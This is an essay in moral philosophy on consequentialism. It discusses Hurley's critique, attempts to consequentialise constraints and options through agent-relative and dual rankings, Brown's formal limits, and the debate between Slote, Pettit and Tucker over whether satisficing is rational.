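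Hurley, in *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle* (2019), argues that the picture depends on confusing two senses in which people bring things about. In the first sense, every action brings something about, whatever the reason for it. If I keep a promise, I bring it about that I kept it. Sometimes I also act *in order to* bring something about, as when I give money to prevent a famine, and then the value of the outcome is my reason for acting. When I keep a promise out of respect for the person I made it to, I bring something about only in the first sense. So the fact that every action brings something about in the first sense does not show that every action aims at an outcome.

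Thomas Nagel, though a critic of consequentialism, had defended the picture in 1970, holding that performing an act is a "degenerate case" of promoting something, namely the occurrence of that act. We can redescribe actions in this way, but the description often seems to misrepresent people's reasons. Hurley draws on Stephen Darwall's remark about people who only want their life story to include having done something. If such a person could bring it about that she had played some music without playing it, she would do so. Most people who want to play music wouldn't, because they want the playing itself.

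The picture is also part of a widely held theory of action and desire, which Hurley calls the Standard Story. According to the theory, every desire is a desire *that* something be the case, and it explains an action by showing how the action would make that thing the case. I flip the switch, for example, because I want the lights to be on. Hurley thinks that consequentialism mostly rests on this theory, and that ethical arguments alone can't dislodge it. He objects that we also want to go for walks and to keep promises, and that the objects of these desires are actions. Defenders of the theory can translate "I want to walk" into "I want it to be the case that I walk". But as Talbot Brewer points out, we can also translate in the other direction, so the possibility of translating doesn't show which form is basic.

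### Cummiskey's review

In *Paul Hurley, Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, a review published in *Utilitas* in March 2026, the consequentialist Cummiskey accepts much of Hurley's book. He agrees that deontologists can endorse the Action Idea and deny that the best action always has the best outcome. But he thinks that Hurley has refuted only one abstract family of arguments for consequentialism. Shelly Kagan, for example, examined the proposed justifications for constraints and options one by one and rejected them, rather than simply relying on the slide from best action to best outcome. Cummiskey also complains that Hurley assumes that consequentialism is unacceptable and that Kantians or Aristotelians can justify constraints.

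These are fair criticisms. Hurley begins with a case against consequentialism, but it consists mostly of judgments about friendship, respect and promises that consequentialists have long tried to accommodate or explain away. The book gives readers who are unsure about those judgments more reason to distrust some of the arguments for consequentialism than to trust the judgments.

Cummiskey is less persuasive when he accuses Hurley of assuming that consequentialists want people to calculate outcomes when making decisions. In his preface, Hurley explains that consequentialists separate what people ought to do from what their reasons ought to be. He illustrates this with Derek Parfit's vicious gangster, who does the right thing when he pays for his coffee out of self-interest. Hurley objects to this separation. He thinks we should look for good reasons to act on, whereas consequentialists look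 for the reasons that it would be useful for us to accept.

They disagree more sharply about Philip Pettit's later work. Pettit argues that consequentialists should encourage people to be honest, respectful and loyal, and to act for the reasons that such people act for. According to Cummiskey, Hurley agrees that these are good reasons, but says that in Pettit's theory they are reasons of the wrong kind, because Pettit justifies them by their results. Cummiskey answers that this begs the question, and it does if Hurley means it as an argument against consequentialists, who think that good results are what justifies a way of thinking. It's more reasonable as a description of what the rest of us might dislike about the theory. Someone with a loyal friend may not care whether he could also defend his loyalty by its results, as Railton's Juan can, but she may well care if those results are supposed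 to be the only thing that makes it right.

Cummiskey also notices that the book contains an argument for consequentialism. The Standard Story is widely accepted for a reason, and if it leads to consequentialism, as Hurley says, then philosophers who accept it have to become consequentialists or give it up. Even if they give it up, Hurley hasn't shown that they can't be consequentialists. Cummiskey suspects that they might be able to keep the Standard Story and reject consequentialism on other grounds, but he doesn't pursue the idea.

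The connection is looser than it first appears. An egoist can accept the Standard Story, since she wants it to be the case that she does well. Someone who refuses to rob the lorry's owner can accept it too, if she wants it to be the case that *she* robs nobody. She acts to bring that about, even if other drivers then commit five robberies. On the Standard Story, people act on desires about how things are to be, but it doesn't require everyone to have the same desires, or anyone to have impartial ones. Hurley recognises this, and says that theories of this sort would support at least a version of the Outcome Idea on which each agent has her own ranking. A consequentialist who adopts that version can put the robbery at the bottom of the relief worker's ranking and tell her to choose whatever is at the top.

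## Changing the ranking so that the right act always comes out on top

A theorist who puts the robbery at the bottom of the relief worker's ranking, and then tells her to choose whatever is at the top, is *consequentialising* the rule against robbery. The theorist keeps the maximising standard but ranks outcomes so that it gives the verdicts of a rival moral theory. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) describes how frustrating this can be to argue with. The critic objects that a judge who convicts an innocent man to avert a riot would bring about the best consequences but would clearly act wrongly. The consequentialist answers that the critic is mistaken about which consequences are best. If the critic cares about the man's rights, the consequentialist can count their violation as a bad consequence, and then the conviction isn't for the best.

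In 1993 James Dreier gave a general method, which counts any feature of an act that the rival theory considers relevant as a feature of the act's outcome. This is always possible because an outcome, in the wide sense, includes the act itself.

The figure of 100 for seizing the lorry already allows for the violence, so the consequentialiser has to say that it allows too little. Suppose she treats the seizure as a grave evil and subtracts another 50. The four outcomes are now worth 50, 90, 60 and 0, so the worker must drive all night. Someone who accepts the constraint but rejects options would reach the same verdict. If the seizure would have brought about an outcome worth 100,000, it would still rank first after subtracting 50, so the new ranking also has a moderate deontologist's threshold. An absolutist could rank outcomes first by whether they contain a seizure, and use the other figures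 only to break ties.

### Why each agent needs her own ranking

This method fails when the worker can stop five other drivers from seizing lorries only by seizing one herself. A bigger penalty strengthens the case for seizing it, since the penalty applies five times if she refrains and once if she seizes the lorry.

We could say that each lorry she seizes is as bad as ten seized by anyone else. But then a colleague who could stop her only by seizing a lorry himself would have to do it, although the constraint applies to him too. Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, sets out the problem with two possible killers. John may not kill one person to prevent George from killing two, and George may not kill one to prevent John from killing two. If *j* is the badness of a killing by John and *g* the badness of a killing by George, the constraint on John requires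 *j* to be greater than 2*g*, and the constraint on George requires *g* to be greater than 2*j*. So *j* must be greater than 4*j*, which is impossible for any positive number. If we make every killing infinitely bad, two killings are no worse than one, so John may either kill one person or let George kill two. But then, as Emet points out, a million killings are no worse than one either.

The contradiction disappears if John and George have different rankings. Amartya Sen proposed agent-relative rankings of this kind in the early 1980s. He asked why the situation after Desdemona's death should have the same moral value from the position of Othello, her husband and killer, as from the position of someone uninvolved. John Broome and Dreier took up the idea in the early 1990s, and Portmore has since done much to develop it.

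Suppose each driver counts a seizure of her own as 20 units of badness and anyone else's as 1. By the worker's ranking, seizing a lorry to prevent five other seizures results in 20 units of badness, and holding back results in 5. She must therefore hold back, and so must any other driver in her position. She would have to seize the lorry if that were the only way to prevent 21 other seizures, so the constraint is again moderate.

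### Today's seizure and next week's

Now suppose that if the worker doesn't seize a lorry today, she will seize five next week. All six seizures would be her own, so each counts as 20 units of badness in her ranking. Seizing one today adds up to 20 and holding back adds up to 100, so she must seize one today. Someone who thinks this is still wrong, as Vallentyne thinks about killing, needs a ranking that is relative to the time as well as the agent. If a seizure today counts as 200 and each later one as 20, she must hold back. But next week a seizure that day will count as 200, so she will rank the same outcomes differently.

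Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, gives a version in which you set a trolley rolling towards five people and can now stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge. If you push him, you will have murdered one person instead of five. Pushing him seems wrong, and Muñoz thinks consequentialisers can get this verdict only by making badness relative to time.

The ranking may not need to refer to time. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore discusses Kamm's case of a man who has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a bystander and puts the body over it. Portmore says that we should minimise treating people merely as means. The man has already treated the five this way, and he can't undo that by saving them. If he shoots the bystander, he will have treated six people merely as means instead of five. So a ranking that doesn't refer to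 time still forbids the shooting.

This reply doesn't cover the lorries, since the worker hasn't yet seized any. Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, would say that her best option is to seize no lorry today or next week, and that she is free to do this. If she is going to lose her mind and start robbing people, she won't be accountable for those robberies. This answer works for most realistic cases, since a person can't usually excuse a robbery by predicting that she'll choose to commit more. But Portmore himself thinks that people should generally prefer not to murder someone now, even to prevent murders of their own later. That seems to give the present murder extra weight, although he says the aim of not treating people merely as means is neutral between times.

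### Allowing people to favour themselves without requiring it

A ranking can reproduce a constraint by placing the forbidden act low. Options are harder to reproduce, because they are permissions. We could try to reproduce Scheffler's prerogative by giving the worker's own interests extra weight in her ranking. The costs to her were 17 for the robbery, 12 for the night drive and 2 for the delivery. If we subtract each cost four more times, the robbery is worth 32, the night drive 42, the delivery 52 and staying at home 0.

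The delivery now ranks first, and a maximiser must choose the first-ranked outcome, so the night drive has become wrong. Slote noticed this problem in the 1980s. If people have to maximise on an agent-relative ranking, they must favour their own projects, although the ranking was meant only to allow this. Ranking the delivery and the night drive equally wouldn't help much, because any small change would break the tie. For example, the night drive would become compulsory if it benefited one more family.

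One solution is to use two rankings. Theodore Sider proposed in 1993 that an act is permissible unless some alternative is better both for everyone in total and for everyone except the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a person who has a severe headache and one aspirin, and meets a stranger with a mild headache. Taking the aspirin is better overall and giving it away is better for others, so she may do either. Sider's theory lets people sacrifice themselves in this way, but it doesn't let them favour themselves. If she has two tablets and needs both for her own pain, while each of two strangers needs only one for the same amount of pain, giving the tablets away is better on both rankings, so she must do it.

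Portmore's *Schefflerian utilitarianism* allows both. It evaluates outcomes by the good of others and by an adjusted total that counts the agent's own welfare ten times. An act is wrong only if some alternative is better on both measures. For the relief worker, we get the good of others by adding her own loss back to each outcome's value, and we get the adjusted total by subtracting ten times that loss from the good of others.

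| Act | Good of others | Adjusted total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the lorry | 117 | −53 | permitted |
| Drive all night | 102 | −18 | permitted |
| Ordinary delivery | 62 | 42 | permitted |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | wrong |
| Seize the lorry, with a penalty of 60 on both rankings | 57 | −113 | wrong |

With the penalty, the theory matches what most people think about all four acts. She mustn't rob the stranger or stay at home, she may make the delivery, and if she drives all night she does more for others than she has to.

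The multiplier of ten is arbitrary, and the second ranking can look like a device for getting the right answers. Portmore tried to do better in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011). According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he argued that any defensible consequentialism must have a dual-ranking structure. The structure also stretches the idea of maximising, because she may choose an outcome that isn't the best on either ranking, as long as no alternative ranks higher on both. Without the penalty, for example, the night drive is permissible even though it comes second on one ranking and third on the other.

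### Brown's limits

In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) argued that consequentialists can use this method on any plausible rival theory. Dreier defends a similar claim, which he calls the Extensional Equivalence Thesis: every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts about every act. The restriction to plausible theories matters because Brown has proved that, on a fairly strict definition of consequentialism, the method fails for some theories.

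Brown represents a moral theory as a rule that determines, for any agent and any finite set of possible outcomes, which of them she may bring about. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes on which the permissible outcomes in any set are the highest-ranked ones. Brown lets "the good" mean whatever we ought to maximise. This definition still has some content, because on some moral theories there is no single thing that we ought to maximise. The term "phlogiston" failed in the same way, since chemists used it for the substance that burning things give off and there turned out to be no such substance.

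A theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions.

- **Agent neutrality.** Any two agents with the same alternatives may choose the same ones.
- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one alternative is always permissible.
- **Dominance.** If *x* is permissible and *y* is wrong in one choice, then *y* is wrong in every choice that includes *x*.

A consequentialist theory clearly meets all three conditions. To prove the converse, Brown recovers the ranking from choices between two outcomes. He counts *x* as at least as good as *y* if an agent may choose *x* when *x* and *y* are the only alternatives. Because there are no dilemmas, this ranks every pair. Dominance prevents cycles in the ranking, and agent neutrality makes it the same for everyone.

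Side constraints violate agent neutrality because, if I violate a right in one outcome and you violate a right in another, I ought to choose the outcome in which you do it, and you ought to choose the one in which I do. An absolutist who forbids every violation of a right, and thinks that rights can conflict, must accept that there are moral dilemmas. Satisficers violate dominance. Brown's example is a satisficer who counts an outcome as good enough if it has at least 0.8 times as much well-being as the best. When the alternatives are worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 is wrong. When they are worth 100, 80 and 60, the threshold is 80, so 80 is permissible although 100 is available.

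Sider's theory violates dominance too, and so does the dual ranking for the relief worker. When all four acts are available, she may drive all night but mustn't stay at home, because the delivery is better than staying at home on both rankings. If she can't make the delivery or seize the lorry, she may stay at home, because the night drive is better for others but staying at home has the higher adjusted total. Many people would agree with both verdicts, which suggests that ordinary beliefs about options don't fit a single fixed ranking.

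Consequentialisers can respond by loosening the definition. To allow dilemmas, Martin Peterson suggests a ranking that goes in a circle, so that every outcome has another above it. To allow violations of dominance, consequentialisers can let the ranking depend on which alternatives are available, just as they let it depend on the agent. Brown objects that many rankings would then fit the same theory equally well. Our choices don't settle how an outcome from my position compares with one from yours, so we can change those comparisons without changing any verdict. There would then be no single thing, the good, for everyone to maximise.

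The objection is sound, but an agent-relative consequentialist can accept it. Brown agrees that such views are coherent, and thinks we should describe them as telling each person to maximise something different. The consequentialiser was already proposing this, though she has to stop speaking of a single good that everyone should maximise.

### Does the ranking explain anything?

*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* distinguishes whether we can consequentialise a theory from whether we should. One reason not to is that a ranking built to fit a set of verdicts can't explain them. Suppose we're told that the worker mustn't seize the lorry because doing so has a lower-ranked outcome than the night drive. If that outcome ranks lower because seizing the lorry is wrong, the ranking hasn't explained why it's wrong. W. D. Ross argued similarly in 1939 that if breaking a promise is a bad thing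 to happen, that is because it's wrong.

The same trick works in other directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that we can "Kantianise" utilitarianism by saying that right acts show respect for humanity, and that an act shows respect for humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. Hurley argues in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* that theories which fit the consequentialist form also fit a deontological one. If so, being able to put a theory into consequentialist form is not evidence for consequentialism.

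Dreier welcomes this result. He thinks a theory and its counterpart are the same view in different notation, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. But two theories can agree about the facts and still explain them differently. Schuessler's example is Ptolemy's astronomy, which for a long time predicted the positions of the stars as well as its sun-centred rival did. Two people who refuse to rob the stranger seem to differ in a similar way if one refuses out of respect for him and the other because a history of the world containing the robbery would rank low.

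For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the ranking explains the verdicts. Seth Lazar consequentialises his own non-consequentialist theory to use the mathematics of decision theory on cases of risk, without concluding that consequentialism is true. It matters more to people who consequentialise because they find consequentialism compelling. Muñoz argues that consequentialising undermines their motive for doing it. He thinks consequentialism is compelling only if acting is nothing more than producing an outcome, and that nobody who holds this view of action can treat killing one person as worse in itself than letting five die.

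### Good relative to whom?

The relief worker's colleagues can understand the claim that it is better if fewer people rob each other. An agent-relative ranking requires them to understand instead that five robberies by others are better *relative to her* than one of her own. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, doubts that we have a notion of "better relative to". It can't mean what is better *for* her, because morality sometimes asks people to do what is worse for them. It doesn't help to call "good relative to" a theoretical term, like "electron", whose meaning comes from the theory, because we could then just as well tell each person to produce whatever is most "orange relative to" her. That would be the same theory under another name, and nobody would find it compelling.

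One reply is that we already use the notion of relative value in everyday life. In an example from Cullity's *Neutral and Relative Value*, my daughter gets a job that your son wanted, and it makes sense for me to think this good and for you to think it bad. This is a decent example, but it depends on our love for our children. It is less obvious that a robbery is worse from the robber's point of view than from anyone else's.

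Portmore replies by basing the ranking on reasons for preferring outcomes. Setting aside the refinement of the second ranking, his view is that a person acts wrongly just when she ought to prefer the prospects of something else she could have done instead. We do have independent beliefs about what people ought to prefer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people. If my child is in the smaller group, I ought to prefer that Sergio save that group, although he ought to save the larger one.

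Emet denies that this helps with constraints, because he doesn't think a person should disfavour her own wrongdoing more than someone else's. He compares wrongdoing with good deeds. If somebody else would help a stranger slightly better than I would, preferring to help him myself would make me a glory-seeker. It would be odd for my bad deeds to be specially important to me if my good ones aren't. The preference against one's own wrongdoing would also have to be very strong, since most people think one may not commit a murder to prevent five others.

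This seems too quick. A driver who has killed a child feels worse than someone who merely heard about it, and we would think less of him if he didn't. The Encyclopedia justifies this by saying that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. But Emet is right that this is an odd thing to emphasise. The lorry's owner has a claim against the worker that she not rob him, whatever she prefers. She might even hope that someone else robs him, if that would stop the other five robberies, and still owe it to him not to do it herself.

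Portmore answers that the preference can come from respect for the victim. The worker should respect the owner, so she should prefer not to use him merely as a means, which is why seizing his lorry is wrong. Portmore also thinks she need not care about keeping her hands clean. In one of his cases, you have given one man a fatal dose of poison and Yasmin has poisoned two others. You have enough antidote to save either your victim or both of hers. Portmore thinks you may prefer to save the two, although letting your own victim die makes you a murderer.

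If respect for the owner explains why the worker ought to prefer not to rob him, it could just as easily explain directly why she mustn't. Portmore thinks it is simpler to explain this through the preference. Even people who believe in constraints agree that we should care about keeping our promises and saving lives, and that other things being equal we should act on those concerns. If weighing them against one another gives the right verdicts, we don't need separate constraints. This is a good argument as long as we can judge how much weight each concern deserves without first deciding which acts are wrong, but it's hard to be confident that we can do that in the case of the five robberies.

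### What "always maximise" excludes

Without any limits on the ranking, consequentialising is too easy. It works for any theory on which at least one available act is always permissible, provided the ranking can differ for each agent, time and choice. In every case, the ranking puts the outcomes of the permissible acts level at the top and all the others below them. An agent who always chooses a top-ranked outcome will do exactly what the original theory permits.

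Changing the ranking in this way works for the rule that any outcome worth at least 50 is good enough, and even for the absurd rule that only the worst available act is right. In this sense satisficers are maximisers too. The method fails only for theories with dilemmas, and Peterson's circular rankings would cover those too. So if any ranking is allowed, "always maximise" rules out almost nothing, and it can't be what Sidgwick and Moore were defending.

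The rule has content only if something other than the verdicts fixes the ranking. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, takes consequentialism to rank options from a neutral perspective. If we require that, a maximiser has to tell the worker to seize one lorry to prevent five similar seizures, other things being equal. If we require the ranking to stay the same whatever other options are available, as Brown does, we exclude his satisficer and the options that the dual ranking allows. Portmore's requirement is looser, but it still means we can't believe both that a mother ought to hand her guilty daughter over to the police and that she ought to prefer not to, although many people do.

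Slote's question of whether consequentialists must maximise therefore makes sense only after we have settled how good the outcomes are. If the night drive is worth 90 and the delivery 60 whatever we think the worker ought to do, a maximiser and a satisficer disagree about the delivery. But if we may change the figures to match our verdicts, both can say that she chose the best outcome.

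## Whether it is irrational to choose an outcome one ranks lower

Suppose the figures stay fixed and the relief worker makes the delivery, although she ranks it at 60 and the night drive at 90. She is *submaximising*, which means knowingly choosing an option that she ranks below another available one. Maximisers call this wrong, and many also make the more basic complaint that it is irrational. If judging one outcome better than another commits a person to choosing the better one, nobody can reasonably settle for an outcome that is merely good enough, wherever satisficers set the threshold.

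Slote tried to answer the complaint with examples that don't involve morality. If someone can sensibly turn down what she knows would be better for herself, then the fact that one option is better isn't enough to make choosing another irrational.

### Three people who settle for less

In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote (1985) describes a man who has to sell his house because he is moving away. He decides on a good price, considering what he paid and what similar houses sell for, and asks for that. He thinks a good price is enough, though he isn't afraid that a higher one would put buyers off and isn't so rich that more money would mean nothing to him.

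In the next example, you are in your office in mid-afternoon. You had a good lunch and are neither hungry nor full. There is a fridge of free snacks beside your desk, and you know you would enjoy one. You aren't dieting, busy or worried about spoiling your dinner, but when someone offers you a snack, you say you're fine as you are.

In the last example, a fairy-tale hero has a single wish and asks for enough money for himself and his family to live comfortably for the rest of their lives. When the wish-giver asks if he would like more, he says no. Slote points out that fairy tales often moralise about human folly, yet this wish doesn't usually count as foolish in them.

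Slote calls these people moderate. They want more good things up to a point, unlike ascetics, who try to get by on as little as possible. They also don't expect moderation to bring them any further benefit, whereas the Epicureans recommended modest desires as a way to a pleasanter life overall.

The man selling his house is close to what Herbert Simon had in mind. In the *Introduction* to a 2004 collection of essays on satisficing, Byron explains that Simon thought people lack the skills to maximise expected utility in most situations, and proposed two simplifications. A person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of giving each one a number. She then chooses an act that is sure to have a satisfactory outcome, so she doesn't have to estimate probabilities. The same idea can be used to decide when to end a search. Someone who needs a wine for dinner can stop looking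 when he finds one that will do.

But Simon didn't recommend turning down a better option that one has already found. Slote quotes him as saying that a firm with several alternatives at or above its target "will choose the best of those known to be available". Simon's satisficer stops searching early, so he may never discover the best option. The office worker and the fairy-tale hero know about the better option, could have it with no extra trouble, and refuse it.

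Maximisers can stop a search early too. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, describes a careful maximiser who weighs the chance and size of a further gain against the cost of looking for it. If a seller has one chance in five of getting an extra $5,000 by waiting, and waiting would cost him $1,500, he should accept the offer he has, since a fifth of $5,000 is only $1,000. A satisficer might accept the same offer at the same moment, but only because it meets his target. Schmidtz thinks people often have good reason to use the satisficer's rule, since they rarely know the probabilities, and finding them out may not be worth the effort.

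Slote therefore changed the house sale example. The seller has a firm and satisfactory bid, and the buyer believes the seller is out of town and won't hear about it for several days. The agent tells the seller to wait, because a better bid may arrive and waiting can't lose him this one. The seller tells the agent to accept at once. He rejects a better prospect, but not a higher bid that he already has.

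### Pettit's objections

Pettit defended some policies of settling for what is good enough, but he gave two arguments against the idea that someone who sees a better option can sensibly turn it down without a further reason.

One argument is that the hero hasn't given a reason for choosing a comfortable income over a larger fortune. He can say he chose the comfortable income because it's enough to live on, but the fortune would be too. Schmidtz makes the same point with a seller who gets two simultaneous offers for a house, of $200,000 and $210,000. The seller prefers the larger offer but finds both satisfactory, so he can't justify taking the smaller one by saying that it's satisfactory.

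Pettit also argues that it is hard to see what it means to rank one option above another if the ranking doesn't dispose a person to choose the higher one. In Byron's example, someone has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz and, all things considered, prefers the Zinfandel at this moment. If he opens the Shiraz because it is satisfactory, we may wonder whether he really preferred the Zinfandel.

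Pettit added that Slote's chooser does all the work of maximising and then gives up the benefit. Ordinary satisficers save themselves the trouble of comparing every option, but Slote's chooser has already compared them and knows which is better.

Pettit also thought that we find Slote's characters reasonable because we supply them with motives. The hero may be afraid of offending the wish-giver, or of being spoiled by too much wealth. If so, he is choosing what he thinks is best for himself, and his case is no problem for maximisers. Similarly, the office worker may not regard the snack as a good thing just then, and the seller may want to be done with the sale. Schmidtz is suspicious of the revised house sale because our feeling that it's sensible to accept a good offer comes from a world in which turning one down is risky, and Slote can't stipulate the risk away and expect us to keep the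 feeling.

Slote accepted that people sometimes have such motives but saw no reason to think they always do. He compared Pettit's approach to that of philosophers who insist that everyone is selfish and that every sacrifice has a hidden selfish motive. The comparison is partly fair, but we usually recognise a sacrifice because we can see what the person made it for, and in Slote's examples it's harder to see what the person gave up the better option for.

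Slote had two answers to the argument about reasons. The first is that people often choose sensibly without a reason for preferring one option to another. Someone facing two equally good staircases, for example, should take either one. This answer doesn't help much, because the hero has a reason to choose differently, whereas a person picking between equally good options does not.

Slote's second answer is better. The fortune is much more than the hero needs, and for a moderate person this can be a reason to refuse it. The comfortable income isn't more than he needs, so Slote has found a difference between the two options. *We Are Optimizers*, a more recent defence of maximising, objects that Slote makes reasons depend too much on temperament. A man going blind from overwork shouldn't insist on the greatest possible wealth, however greedy he is, so having a certain outlook isn't enough to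 make a choice reasonable. That is right, but it doesn't show that the moderate person's outlook is bad. A more basic difficulty for Slote is that "more than I need" isn't obviously a complaint. Most people would take a hotel room with more space than they need if it cost the same.

Slote could also reply to Pettit's point about ranking that a judgment about what is better keeps its meaning even when a person doesn't act on it. A soldier who gives up his life for others may know that surviving would be better for him. The moderate person's judgments about what would be better for him also influence many of his choices, since he would take great wealth over poverty and usually prefers the better to the worse.

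Someone might still accuse the hero of weakness of will in Davidson's sense. Slote answered that the hero judges only that the *result* of asking for more would be better for him, not that asking for more would be the better thing to do. Hurley later distinguished the best outcome from the best thing to do in much the same way. This distinction answers the charge of weakness of will, but the hero still needs to explain why asking for less was the better thing to do, which depends on the earlier argument about reasons.

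### Choosing less for a reason

In *How to think about satisficing*, Tucker (2016) thinks the two sides have often talked past each other because there are two ways of knowingly choosing less than the best. He considers only situations where the agent knows all her options and how they rank, so she can't plead ignorance.

A *motivated submaximiser* wants as much of some good as she can get, but chooses less because of something else she cares about. Tucker lists four motives that many philosophers accept. She may have no best option. She may have special ties to particular people, such as family. She may be pursuing two goods with no common scale, so that getting the most of one means getting less of the other. Or the best option may violate someone's rights.

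A *satisficer*, in Tucker's sense, wants a certain amount for its own sake, rather than as much as she can get. She chooses a lesser option because it gives her that amount. She could have chosen the better option, and she doesn't settle for less as a means to something else, such as a more contented life.

The relief worker who won't take the lorry because it belongs to someone else is a motivated submaximiser. So is one who makes the delivery to avoid a night drive that would do her serious harm, if she gives that harm more weight than it has in the impartial ranking. Pettit's argument about reasons doesn't apply to either of them, because each has a reason for choosing the lower-ranked outcome, though we can dispute whether it is good enough. The argument does apply to a worker who could deliver either of two loads with the same effort, knows that one would help the village more, and takes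 the other because it is good enough. It also applies to the man in Bradley's example who leaves his couch to prevent good for no reason.

In *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought*, van Roojen (2004) reaches a similar conclusion from the other direction. He argues that if non-consequentialism is rational, so is choosing less than the best, provided that some reasons for acting don't come from maximising any kind of value, including agent-relative value. If the worker's refusal to rob the stranger were only a way of getting what ranks highest for *her*, as consequentialisers propose, she wouldn't be choosing less than the best.

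Consequentialists have fewer ways to defend submaximising. Tucker points out that motivated submaximising makes sense only if something besides the goodness of the options affects what one may choose. Slote's thesis that only the goodness of the consequences matters rules this out, so Turri, Rogers and Chappell can answer Pettit only because they let sacrifice or effort count as well.

According to Tucker, even Slote's examples don't clearly support satisficing in the strict sense. In a 1989 book expanding his view, Slote held that a moderate person always has some reason to choose what is best for her, but that not needing it can outweigh that reason. Not needing something is then a competing motive, so the moderate person is much closer to a motivated submaximiser than to a strict satisficer. Tenenbaum notes in *Acting and satisficing* that Slote later changed his mind about satisficing.

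### Reasons that don't require anything

Tucker nevertheless thinks that Pettit and his allies haven't refuted strict satisficing. He takes their argument to have two premises:

1. If one option is better than another, we have some reason to choose it over the other.
2. If we have a reason to choose one option over another, we may choose the other only if some competing consideration favours it.

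Tucker accepts the first premise and rejects the second. He holds that a reason can *require* an act, so that failing to do it is inappropriate unless there is a competing reason. For example, the pain of an operation requires me to avoid the operation unless I need it to save my life. A reason can also merely *justify* an act, making it sensible to do but not a mistake to omit. The pleasure of the afternoon snack may only justify eating it. Vallentyne's non-insistent reasons play a similar role in morality.

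A satisficer can then say that we are required to choose a better option only when the alternative isn't good enough. When the alternative is good enough, the fact that an option is better justifies choosing it but doesn't require it. On this view, someone who turns down a better life for a good one isn't ignoring a requirement. Her choice doesn't frustrate her own aims either, since she wanted a good life and has one.

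This view is consistent, and Tucker is right that opponents have mostly taken the second premise for granted. He quotes Kagan, whose main defence of it was that the alternative is "hard to imagine". But suppose that a life is good enough at 50. Someone choosing between lives worth 49 and 51 must then take the better one, while someone choosing between 51 and 1,000 may take the worse. It's strange that we should be required to take a gain of 2 but not a gain of 949. Norcross used his two gods to make a similar point about the line between a good world and a bad one. A satisficer can reply that the first person needs the improvement and the second doesn't, and that need matters more than size. That may convince some people, but Tucker admits that he has no positive argument for the theory, and describes the result as a kind of stalemate.

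Kraay (2021), in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*, discusses Tucker's distinction in the philosophy of religion. Kraay had argued in 2013 that some well-known replies to arguments for atheism rely on the idea that God satisfices, and that nobody has shown this idea to be coherent or proper. Tucker agreed about satisficing but thinks these replies really involve motivated submaximising. God is an interesting test case because an all-knowing and all-powerful being can find the best option without effort and is not limited by time or fear. If such a being chose less than the best, we would have to look for another kind of motive or accept that there was none.

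### A case that could decide it

To test Pettit's view, we therefore need an unusual person, someone who knows all her options, ranks them on one scale after counting every advantage and disadvantage, has no competing motive, and still chooses less because it is enough. *We Are Optimizers* contains an example that comes close. Moe has five firm offers for his house, each 20 percent higher than the one before. He knows all the offers in advance, loses nothing by waiting, and only the price affects his well-being. If the lowest offer is $100,000, the fourth is $172,800 and the fifth is $207,360. It is hard to see why he would accept the fourth.

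Slote denied that a moderate seller should refuse a firm $90,000 when the alternative is $80,000. He argued that holding out for more can be a kind of grubbing, but accepting an offer already on the table is not. He added that the seller might need the extra $10,000 one day. Tenenbaum uses this sort of contrast to pose a dilemma for satisficers. If being good enough always makes a choice rational, a seller may rationally take a written offer of $150,000 over one of $160,000, which seems absurd. If it does so only in special circumstances, such as when holding out would be stressful, the maximiser can say those circumstances are the real reason for settling.

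Small details can also decide whether someone counts as submaximising. Patricia Greenspan described being on holiday on the Italian Riviera and turning down a trip to Rome, where she would have been happier, because she was content where she was. *We Are Optimizers* reconstructs the case with numbers. If she has seven days left, each worth 10 on the Riviera, staying is worth 70. If a day in Rome is worth 12, but she would lose a day travelling and the hassle would subtract 2, going is also worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, so she loses nothing by staying. If the hassle subtracted only 1, she would be submaximising by staying, but it's doubtful that she or anyone else could tell the difference.

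The fairy tale is the most promising case for Slote, because the hero's needs are certain to be met for life, but some details need changing. The wish-giver should offer exactly two lives, since if wishes have no upper limit there may be no best one to refuse. Both lives are comfortable, and the hero believes the second would be much happier. Neither would corrupt him, offend anyone or affect other people, and he doesn't value moderation for its own sake. He takes the first and says it's enough. Many people who sympathise with the original hero would probably want to ask this one what he had against the happier life, and would be baffled if he said "nothing". That reaction favours Pettit. It may be weaker if we imagine happiness mainly as contentment, since a contented person doesn't feel that anything is missing. This would fit with Hurka's view that satisficing suits subjective goods best.

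Even if the hero is reasonable, his example gives only limited support to satisficing in morality. He gives up a benefit of his own, and we tend to think that people may do that, even foolishly. The worker who takes the less useful of two loads, when the better one would be no more of a burden to her, gives up a benefit that would have gone to the villagers. She can't waive it on their behalf, and her belief that they had enough is a weak justification to offer them.

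## When no available outcome ranks highest

The wish-giver had to offer the hero exactly two lives so that one would rank first and the maximiser would get a fair test. Suppose instead that the hero may name any whole number *n* of gold pieces. Each extra piece does him less good than the one before, and the outcome is worth 1 − 1/*n*. The outcome is worth 0 for one piece, 0.5 for two, 0.9 for ten and 0.999999 for a million. Whatever number he names, the next one up would be slightly better, so there is no best wish.

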